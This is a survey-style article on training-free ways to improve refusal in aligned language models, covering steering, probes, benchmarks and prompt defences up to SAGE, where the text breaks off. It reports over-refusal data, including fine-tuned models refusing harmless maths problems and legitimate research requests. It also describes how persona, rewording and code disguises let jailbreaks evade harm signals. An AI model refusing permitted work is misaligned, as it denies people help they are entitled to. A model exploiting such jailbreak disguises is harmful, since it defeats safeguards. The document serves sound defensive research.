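# Improving refusal in aligned language models without further training

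## Refusal training, its failures, and what counts as training-free

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and the result is called an aligned model. Aligned models still answer some harmful requests, including ones they label harmful when asked to classify them, and they refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers usually respond with more training, which requires data and computing time and can damage what the model has already learned. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried to improve refusal without further training, by changing the model's input, intervening while it runs, or editing its weights directly.

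### From request to reply

A user who asks a language model "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program. Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about 30 to 40 in the small open models common in this research. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions. For example, a head working at "process" can copy information from "kill". Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately.

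Both kinds of component add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the stream as it leaves. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Since the layers only ever add, a vector that somebody inserts at layer 15 remains in the sum that layer 16 and all later layers read, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

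*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how, after the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "To", the start of an answer, has a logit of 5 and "Sorry" has a logit of 3, "To" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Adding 3 to the logit of "Sorry" makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "To". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so the first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is a refusal.

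A method can act at four places on this path. It can change the prompt before the first layer processes it, or the logits just before the software picks a token. In between, it can change the activations, usually by steering, which means replacing an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen vector and the steering strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. It can also change the weights, the stored numbers inside the heads and MLPs, which alters the model's behavior on every later request.

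### How models learn to refuse, and where it goes wrong

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good replies and adjusts the model's weights until those replies become likely. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training pairs, yet the trained model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the chat model towards replies that this network scores highly. Some newer preference optimisation methods skip the second network and train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

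Neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference optimisation reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied different kinds of refusal training to copies of three base models, which had no alignment training. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests answered from 65.5% to 34.3% on one test set, but refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 6% to 59.6%. With preference optimisation, the model answered 1.2% of the harmful requests and refused 34.4% of the harmless questions. The same preference-trained model answered 21.8% of the harmful requests in a different test set, which used adversarial wording.

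A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded so that an aligned model answers it. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give a good explanation of over-refusal. A harmful training example, such as a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, also contains harmless material such as the cabinet, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps". Training links all of it to refusal. To test this, they removed the harmful part from their training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning. The model refused 3.6% of them before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone. When they mixed in ordinary requests with ordinary answers and gave the harmful examples only a fifth of the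 weight, it still refused 71% of the remainders and 45% of loose paraphrases of them.

Developers train models against over-refusal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers tracked policy violations and false refusals together and added "borderline" training prompts, which resemble harmful ones but are paired with helpful answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false refusals when the training replies give only the reason for declining and omit the refusal statement. Over-refusal persists in at least some subjects, though. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of frontier models on biology, three models refused more than half of the prompts that the testers had written as legitimate research requests.

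### Degrees of "training-free"

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "training-free" for methods that intervene before, during or after the model generates a reply, instead of fine-tuning it. A workable definition is any method that doesn't run gradient training (repeated small adjustments of weights to reduce an error) on the model's own weights. This includes direct edits to the weights, as well as methods that fit something other than the model's weights, though what they fit varies widely.

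The strictest training-free methods only add text. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang et al., 2025) presents one such defence, SAGE. It places instructions before the user's request, telling the model to judge the request first and reply accordingly. Nothing is fitted, but someone has to write the instructions and check that they work.

Other methods compute a refusal direction from example requests. The researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, records the activations, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. Steering the model along the resulting vector makes refusal more likely. Nguyen and colleagues computed theirs from 256 pairs of prompts. The method involves choosing and using data, but no optimisation. The direction is only one candidate for how a model represents refusal, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction can steer refusal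 successfully without being the whole representation.

Other methods fit a small statistical model on top of the large one, such as a linear regression or a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from activations. Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head and kept the 16 best. The added classifiers have about 4,000 parameters in total, while the large model has billions. This is still training in the ordinary sense, with about 8,000 labelled prompts and a loss function, and any gaps in the labels carry over to the probes. Song, Xie and Yin attribute half of the method's success to the dataset.

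Methods that use a helper model are a borderline case. SafeDecoding, which Song and colleagues use as a point of comparison, adjusts the choice of tokens using an auxiliary model fine-tuned for safety. The weights of the model that serves users do not change, but someone must fine-tune the auxiliary model and then run both. Pan and colleagues count similar arrangements as training-free, including pairings of a large unaligned model with a small aligned one. Because the label can cover methods like these, whether a method avoids the burden of training is better judged by what it fits and on what data.

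Separate guard models screen the request or the finished exchange from outside the language model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists input and output guards among the stages of defence. They can block a harmful answer without improving the model's own refusal.

How much access a method needs depends mostly on where it acts.

| Where the method acts | What the operator must be able to do | Who can use it |
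|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add to or rewrite the text the model receives | Anyone, including a customer of a closed model |
| Logits | See the scores for possible next tokens and change them before the choice | The developer, and anyone running a downloaded model; customers of a closed model only as far as its provider allows |
| Activations | Read vectors inside the layers while the model runs and, for steering, change them | The developer, and anyone running a downloaded model with software that exposes its layers |
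| Weights | Change the stored parameters and run the altered copy | The developer, and holders of downloadable weights whose licence permits changes |

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) belongs only to the first row because it transforms the prompt without access to weights, gradients, activations or logits. Many methods fit more than one row, and these are classified by the most demanding row. AISA changes only logits, but its probes read attention heads, so a customer of a closed model cannot use it. Its intended users include platforms that are responsible for a model's output but run it under a licence that forbids changing the weights.

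### Measuring refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The simplest way to compute it is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count every reply without one as a successful attack. This keyword matching used to work fairly well. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found that it differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% on one model of the time and 1.2% on another. It does worse on current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts to six commercial models and compared a search for refusal openings with the agreed verdict of two judge models. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.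 For Claude Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model declines in conversational language.

Many papers therefore add a harm score from a judge, a language model that reads the reply and rates it, typically from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). This score can differ widely from the keyword measure. With one prompt-based defence on Llama-3.1-8B, Ding and colleagues recorded a keyword attack success rate of 50% on one family of jailbreak prompts, but an average harm score of 1.54. Many of the replies counted as successful attacks must have lacked a stock refusal phrase but given the attacker little or nothing. When the two measures disagree, the judge's score is the better guide to harm, though it depends on which judge the researchers chose.

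XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is a benchmark for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types, from double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") to violence in video games, plus 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model first declines and then helps anyway. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. The test leaves little room for improvement in current commercial models, for which Jordan found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8%. It still distinguishes between small open models, and the ones that Nguyen and colleagues trained had rates from 0.8% to 62.4%.

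OR-Bench is larger and harder. Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic prompts and rewrite them into harmless ones that still look suspect, and three other models voted on which were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The hard subset contains about 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three leading models of 2024. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts serves as a check on models that answer everything. On the hard subset, Jordan's six models wrote refusals to between 6% and 33% of the prompts. Opus 5 wrote the fewest, at 6.2%, but a classifier run by its provider stopped another 17.4% of the prompts. A test through a commercial interface can therefore count both the model's refusals and a classifier's blocks, and changing how the model refuses affects only the model's refusals.

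A defence can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers usually check for this with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level maths problems. One defence that Ding and colleagues tested for comparison lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 72% to 61% on MMLU and from 93% to 88% on GSM8K.

An attack success rate means little without an over-refusal rate. In a hypothetical example, four models receive the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

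| Invented model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ordinary aligned model | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| The same model with a defence | 4 | 30 | 17 |

The first model has a perfect score on attack success rate, but Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The last two rows show a more realistic way the metric can mislead. The defence cuts the attack success rate by four fifths, but it prevents 25 harmless answers along with 16 harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful answers would have enabled and how many requests of each kind people send, which neither rate measures.

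Real models come close to the first row. Xue and colleagues took an uncensored Llama 3, which others had trained to be helpful without safety constraints, and fine-tuned it on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions. Its attack success rate fell from at least 80% to at most 1.4% on three benchmarks, but it also refused between 57% and 99.9% of the requests in five harmless sets, including 96% of the maths problems in GSM8K. Milder versions of this trade-off were common among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues compared in 2024, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Training-free methods showed the trade-off too. A system prompt asking GPT-3.5-turbo to be both helpful and safe made it refuse around 35% more of the toxic prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) concludes that test sets for safety tuning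 need legitimate requests from close to the boundary, because a stricter model starts refusing those first. The same applies to methods without training.

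## Whether models recognise harm they fail to refuse

Training-free methods can only use what a model already contains, so they can help with a disguised harmful request only if the model detects the harm but answers anyway. A method can then try to use that recognition to trigger a refusal. Otherwise, the model needs more training or an outside filter. Researchers have looked for such recognition by asking models directly and by examining their activations.

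### Judging a request and answering it

Ding and colleagues gave five open models 500 jailbreak prompts of one family, in which an ordinary-looking task contains a harmful request. Each model judged whether each prompt was harmful and, in a separate run, replied to it. GPT assessed whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Judged the prompt harmful | Replied safely | Judged it harmful but gave a harmful reply | Missed the harm but replied safely |
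|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of the prompts as harmful but resisted only 8%. The gap between these two rates depends on how the harmful request is disguised as well as on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest gap on these prompts, but on another family of prompts it identified 100% as harmful and resisted only 34%. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap, since the 70B Llama identified more of the 500 prompts than the 8B version but resisted fewer.

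All 500 prompts were harmful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and Qwen2.5-72B's perfect score doesn't prove that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A safe reply doesn't prove that a model recognised the harm either, since Llama-3.1-8B replied safely to 63 prompts that it had failed to identify as harmful in the other run.

To find out why the two runs differ, Ding and colleagues compared the final-layer activations at the last token of 100 harmless requests, 100 plain harmful requests and 100 jailbreak prompts. They reduced each activation vector to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models they examined, a straight line separated the plain harmful requests from the harmless ones, but the jailbreak prompts had shifted towards the harmless side. Adding an instruction to judge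 the request moved them back towards the harmful side.

A difference in the final-layer vector at the last token is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. That vector determines the logits for the first word of the reply, so it will differ between a model about to write "I cannot" and one about to write "Sure", whatever the reason for the different replies.

Ding and colleagues also measured which words in the prompt had the most influence. They deleted each token in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They call the result attention, although it doesn't come from the attention heads. From the 15 most influential tokens, $T_{15}$, and the tokens of the original harmful request, $T_{\mathrm{req}}$, they computed an overlap ratio:

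$$\mathrm{AOR} = \frac{|T_{15} \cap T_{\mathrm{req}}|}{|T_{\mathrm{req}}|}$$

On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the proportion of tokens that were influential was 0.33 when the model judged the prompt and 0.16 when it answered. For a request of twelve tokens, that is about four influential tokens when judging and two when answering. Llama-3.1-8B showed a smaller difference, 0.30 against 0.21. In one example, the most influential words included "stealing" and "hacking" when the model judged the prompt, and "create" and "summarize" when it answered.

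The harmful words have more influence during judging partly because the task asks about harm. The top words during judging also included "cannot" and "assist", which come from the judging instruction. Still, the result suggests that models fail to refuse harm they can recognise because, when they simply reply, the surrounding task influences the output more and the harmful words influence it less.

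### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Telling a model to judge whether a request is harmful might itself cause the model to recognise the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by reading activations on requests with no such instruction. Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens between the user's last word and the reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the user's last token with those at the last marker token.

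Requests were grouped by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests formed two reference clusters, against which the model's mistakes were compared. At the user's last token, the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful cluster, and those for harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the accepted harmless cluster. At the last marker token the pattern reversed, and each mistake was closer to the cluster that had received the same response, whether acceptance or refusal. So activations at the user's last token reflect whether a request is harmful, while those at the last marker token reflect whether the model will refuse it.

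*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the counterargument that the activations at the marker token might also represent harmfulness, and that the model might misjudge exactly the requests it handles wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

Their harmfulness direction is a difference of averages, like the refusal direction, but it comes from the user's last token instead of the last marker token. A standard way to compare two directions is their cosine similarity,

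$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1. Yet steering harmless requests along either direction made models refuse them, so counting refusals can't tell the two apart.

They solved this by asking a question for which the refusal-like answer means "harmless". After a request to make a cake, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. When they asked the same question about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", meaning that the request could not cause harm.

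The bomb result makes more sense if the refusal direction raises the probability of words that models use in refusals than if it represents a considered decision to decline. Under a forum post of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may just elicit refusal words directly. The harmfulness direction can't just favour the word "Certainly", because it produces refusals on ordinary requests.

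Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a single harmfulness direction may miss some kinds of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

The researchers used these results to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation belongs with the harmful or the harmless cluster. An operator could then cut off the reply to a flagged request. Building the detector requires example requests to form the clusters, but no training of the model. On Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts correctly, which was one of its best results. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned guard model, classified 17.8% correctly.

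Some disguises also suppress the harmfulness signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, though the separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. At layer 27, the team measured how strongly successful jailbreak prompts of three types activated each direction:

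- Prompts that assign the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction and suppressed the refusal direction. This is the pattern that the phrase "knows but doesn't refuse" describes.
- Prompts that reword the request did the reverse, activating refusal and suppressing harmfulness, and still obtained harmful answers.
- Prompts that present the request as code suppressed both and lay close to harmless prompts.

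A method that reads only the prompt's activations would find little sign of harm in the code case. Chua and colleagues therefore also examined the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. On both measures, the activations for persona and rewording prompts resembled those for ordinary harmful prompts. The activations for code prompts also separated from the harmless group, but more weakly. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. A more modest reading is that harmful text is easier to detect than a disguised request for it. Either way, a signal that appears during the reply can come too late to stop the model from writing the opening.

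The jailbreak prompts in Ding and colleagues' plots also included a code disguise, and the judging instruction moved the group as a whole back towards the harmful side. A signal that is missing when the model only reads a prompt may therefore appear when the model is instructed to judge the prompt.

### Refusal before safety training, and confidence afterwards

Some of the link between harmful requests and refusal exists before safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, which had not gone through chat training. The base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The matching chat models refused 90% and 3%. Steering the base models along a refusal direction raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and a direction taken from the chat model also worked.

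Contaminated training data could explain the base models' refusals. Two of the models learned from data collected after ChatGPT's release, which may have contained its refusals, and readers pointed out that developers now filter such data or add synthetic text. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned almost entirely from older data and still refused about half of the harmful requests. However, its refusals were short and blunt, and steering often made it say that it didn't understand. A check reported in the discussion below the post found that Pythia 12B, another older model, had a refusal rate of 13%. The test prompts also labelled the speaker as an assistant, so a base model may simply be predicting that an assistant would decline. The results support an early association between harm and refusal, but they don't show that a base model assesses harm.

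The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* describes a similar mixture of early and late learning. Steering the finished chat model with directions taken from late in Olmo's pretraining had modest effects, but directions from any stage after pretraining worked much better.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, looked for recognition in the model's confidence. They measured the entropy of each next-token choice and averaged it over the $T$ tokens of a reply:

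$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Low entropy means the model strongly favours one continuation.

Across 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four models, refusals had lower average entropy than harmful answers. The gap was 0.684 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.477 versus 1.161) and smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.365. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that models "inherently 'know' when they should refuse".

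However, the entropies of individual harmful answers and refusals overlap considerably. On Llama-3.1-8B, the averages for the two groups are about one standard deviation apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen harmful answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal about 76% of the time. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the averages are 0.58 standard deviations apart, this would happen about 66% of the time.

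The entropy gap also has a simpler explanation than the model recognising harm, and Shen and colleagues give much of it themselves. Training repeats a small set of refusal phrases until they become highly predictable, whereas a harmful answer, like any long answer, can be worded in many ways. The gap shows that refusals are well trained, which a method can exploit, but high entropy doesn't identify a reply as harmful. Shen and colleagues used low entropy as a reward in reinforcement learning, so their method requires training.

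### What probes detect

Researchers usually use a probe to read harmfulness from a model's activations, but a probe can score well without detecting harm. In most test collections, the harmful and harmless requests come from different sources and differ in style as well as content, so a probe can tell them apart by style alone.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this by training probes on the last token's activation in the final layer, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two collections, but fell sharply on harmful collections that the probes had not seen. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on held-out requests but 29% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on a different harmful collection,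 fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4% on those two sets.

Further experiments suggest what the probes had learned. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases, without the language model's activations. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on familiar data does not require an understanding of harm. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the request, also reached 94% to 98% on familiar data.

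Second, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have classified these sentences as harmless, but probes for three models did so for only 21% to 26% of the altered AdvBench requests. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content to remove the phrasing typical of harmful datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless, so phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

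Third, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark. Using such a probe to decide when to refuse would risk rejecting many safe prompts.

These results don't show that the models lack the relevant ability. When Wang and colleagues asked three models to classify requests, accuracy was between 96.5% and 99.8% on AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% on two collections of ordinary requests. The second result shows that the models weren't calling everything harmful, which partly fills a gap in Ding and colleagues' test, where harmless requests were missing. But ordinary requests are easy to classify, and the figures don't cover harmless sentences with alarming words or phrasing, which caused the probes' worst errors.

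The collapse on new datasets also needs careful interpretation, because accuracy depends on the score above which a probe flags a request as harmful. Suppose this threshold is 0.5, two harmful requests score 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. The probe misses both harmful requests even though it ranks them above the harmless ones.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request $x^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one $x^-$, with ties counting half:

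$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless ones flagged, at every threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One AUC point is 0.01. In the invented example above, accuracy on harmful requests is zero and the AUC is 1.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether probes generalise better when the model has to classify the request. They trained each probe on 12 of 13 benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. Before reading the activation, they added a short text after the user's request. The software discards this text after the reading, so the reply to the user does not change. The table gives the average change in AUC points on nine unseen datasets, compared with adding nothing.

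| Text added after the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to classify a prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points, and the AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains came where the probe had been weak. On HarmBench, for example, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 81 to 91 points. Qwen3.5-9B already had an AUC near the maximum and gained little.

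Without any added text, David and Fomin's Llama probe ranked unseen HarmBench requests far better than chance, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught 29% of them at best. The experiments used different measures, and David and Fomin trained on many datasets while Wang and colleagues trained on two at a time. Narrow training data and a badly placed cut-off probably explain some of the low detection rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

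The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones on Llama and Gemma. This answers one part of Wang and colleagues' objection, because the gain can't come from alarming words in the instruction. It also weakens the case that the instruction helps by directing the model's attention to harm. Framing the task as classification seems to be enough to make the two kinds of request easier to rank. Naming the real classes did help when only 1% false alarms were allowed. David and Fomin acknowledge that their added text is itself a pattern of phrasing, and they don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

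The same finding makes the activation plots described earlier harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues compared prompts with and without a judging instruction. They did not test an instruction to sort prompts into A and B, so some of the movement they observed may come from the format of the task.

The objection is somewhat weaker against Zhao and colleagues' evidence. At the user's last token, harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster, which is the opposite of the error that Wang and colleagues' probes made on XSTest. The steering test also changed the model's stated judgement, which a passive classifier cannot do. But Latent Guard depends on the examples that form its clusters, and an operator would need to test it on harmless requests with suspicious phrasing before relying on it.

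### Checking an answer

A model that recognises a harmful request may still fail to recognise a harmful answer, including its own. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, tested this on small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used Llama Guard 3 to label the models' answers to jailbreak prompts as safe or unsafe. They then gave the model the safety rules, the prompt and the answer, and asked whether the answer followed the rules.

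Conventional safety training made the models' answers safer but didn't make the models better at judging safety. Zhang and colleagues scored the judgements with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell steadily during safety training for a distilled 8B Llama model and stayed around the level of random guessing for a 7B Qwen model. They argue that this kind of training teaches safe behaviour without an understanding of why an answer is safe.

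The result is limited because the models were small, distilled from a larger one, and started with little safety training, and because any disagreement with Llama Guard counted as an error. It doesn't contradict the high scores for judging requests, since the task and the models were different. But it is a reason for caution about methods that have a model check its own finished answer, because that ability needs separate testing. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only to verify answers, the models also wrote safer answers. This suggests the ability is worth having, although acquiring it this way takes fine-tuning.

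### What "knowledge" can mean here

Saying that a model "knows" a request is harmful can safely mean that the model classifies it correctly when asked, with stated rates of accuracy and false alarms. It can also mean that the model's activations contain a signal that tracks harmfulness across datasets and wordings, and that altering this signal changes the model's judgement. Good evidence supports the first meaning for plain requests and several kinds of disguised request. Experiments that alter the signal support the second in a few models, but researchers still disagree about how well the signal carries over to new kinds of request.

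Neither meaning implies that the model judges a request harmful while replying and then ignores that judgement, though persona prompts come closest to this. With the code disguise, the activations on the prompt give little sign of harm, and the model may recognise the harm only when instructed to judge it. This matters when choosing a method, because an instruction to judge can produce a missing signal, whereas steering based on the prompt's activations needs the signal to be there already.

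## Prompts that make the model judge a request before answering

The simplest way to use a model's ability to recognise harm is to add text to the prompt that reminds the model to be responsible, shows it sample refusals or tells it to judge the request before replying. Researchers published five such defences in 2023 and early 2024. SAGE, from 2025, is designed to turn the model's judgement into a refusal more directly.

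### Early defences, 2023 and 2024

Self-Reminder puts one instruction before the user's request and another after it, both telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), Xie, Yi and colleagues tested it on 580 prompts that combined 58 jailbreak prompts with ten harmful instructions. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT and from 20% to 5% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, a chat model without alignment training, it fell only from 87% to 70%. They attribute this smaller drop to reminders working only if the model has already learned the values they refer to. Requests for misinformation were harder to stop than openly malicious ones, perhaps because they contain fewer words that signal bad intent.

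A second approach is to show the model how to refuse. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* by placing one or two sample exchanges, each a harmful request and a refusal, before the user's request. On Llama 2, the examples cut the success rate of one automated attack from 21% to zero.

To explain the effect, they treat the model's replies as a mixture of a harmful source with weight $\lambda$ and a safe source with weight $1-\lambda$. They assume that the safe source is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the harmful one to produce each sample refusal. After $k$ samples, the odds that the next reply comes from the safe source are then at least

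$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

With invented values of $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 2$, the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to about 218 to 1 after two examples, so a couple could be enough. But the theory also assumes that the wording of the request does not affect the two weights, so it is a poor account of jailbreak prompts, which succeed because of their wording.

The goal prioritisation prompt explicitly ranks safety above helpfulness and gives two examples: a harmless request with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. It also tells the model to write short "internal thoughts" before its final response, and the developer can hide these thoughts from the user. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method reduced the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%,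 compared with 28.1% for Self-Reminder. The rate was 10.8% without the examples and 10.5% without the internal thoughts.

The prompt was much less effective on weaker models. On Vicuna-7B the rate fell from 57.8% to 35%, while on the larger Vicuna-33B it fell from 68.2% to 19.2%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions. The prompt also made Vicuna-7B less useful. On one set of harmless questions, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-7B's answers to those of a reference model 72.5% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it.

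Intention analysis uses two calls to the model. The first asks for the essential intention behind the request, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The second includes that analysis and asks for a reply that follows the model's safety policy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) reported in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* that average attack success fell from 79% to 2.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 13.8% to 0.06% on Llama-3-8B. On Llama, however, the time per request rose from 7.4 to 10.6 seconds, and a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's on 69.6% of ordinary questions, down from 78.8%.

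In self-examination, the model finishes its answer before a second call asks whether the text is harmful. If the verdict is yes, the software can withhold the answer. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet, when the question came before the text, but 9% when it came after. It caught at least 96% of the harmful answers in either order. The sample was small, though, and Llama 2 still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers when the question came after the text.

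### How SAGE works

SAGE combines judging and replying in a single call. Its prompt has three parts:

1. **A judging instruction.** The model must check the content of the request for explicit or implicit harm, including attempts to bypass ethical guidelines. It must also check the task around that content, by breaking a complex request into its components and looking for harm inside a task that seems innocent.
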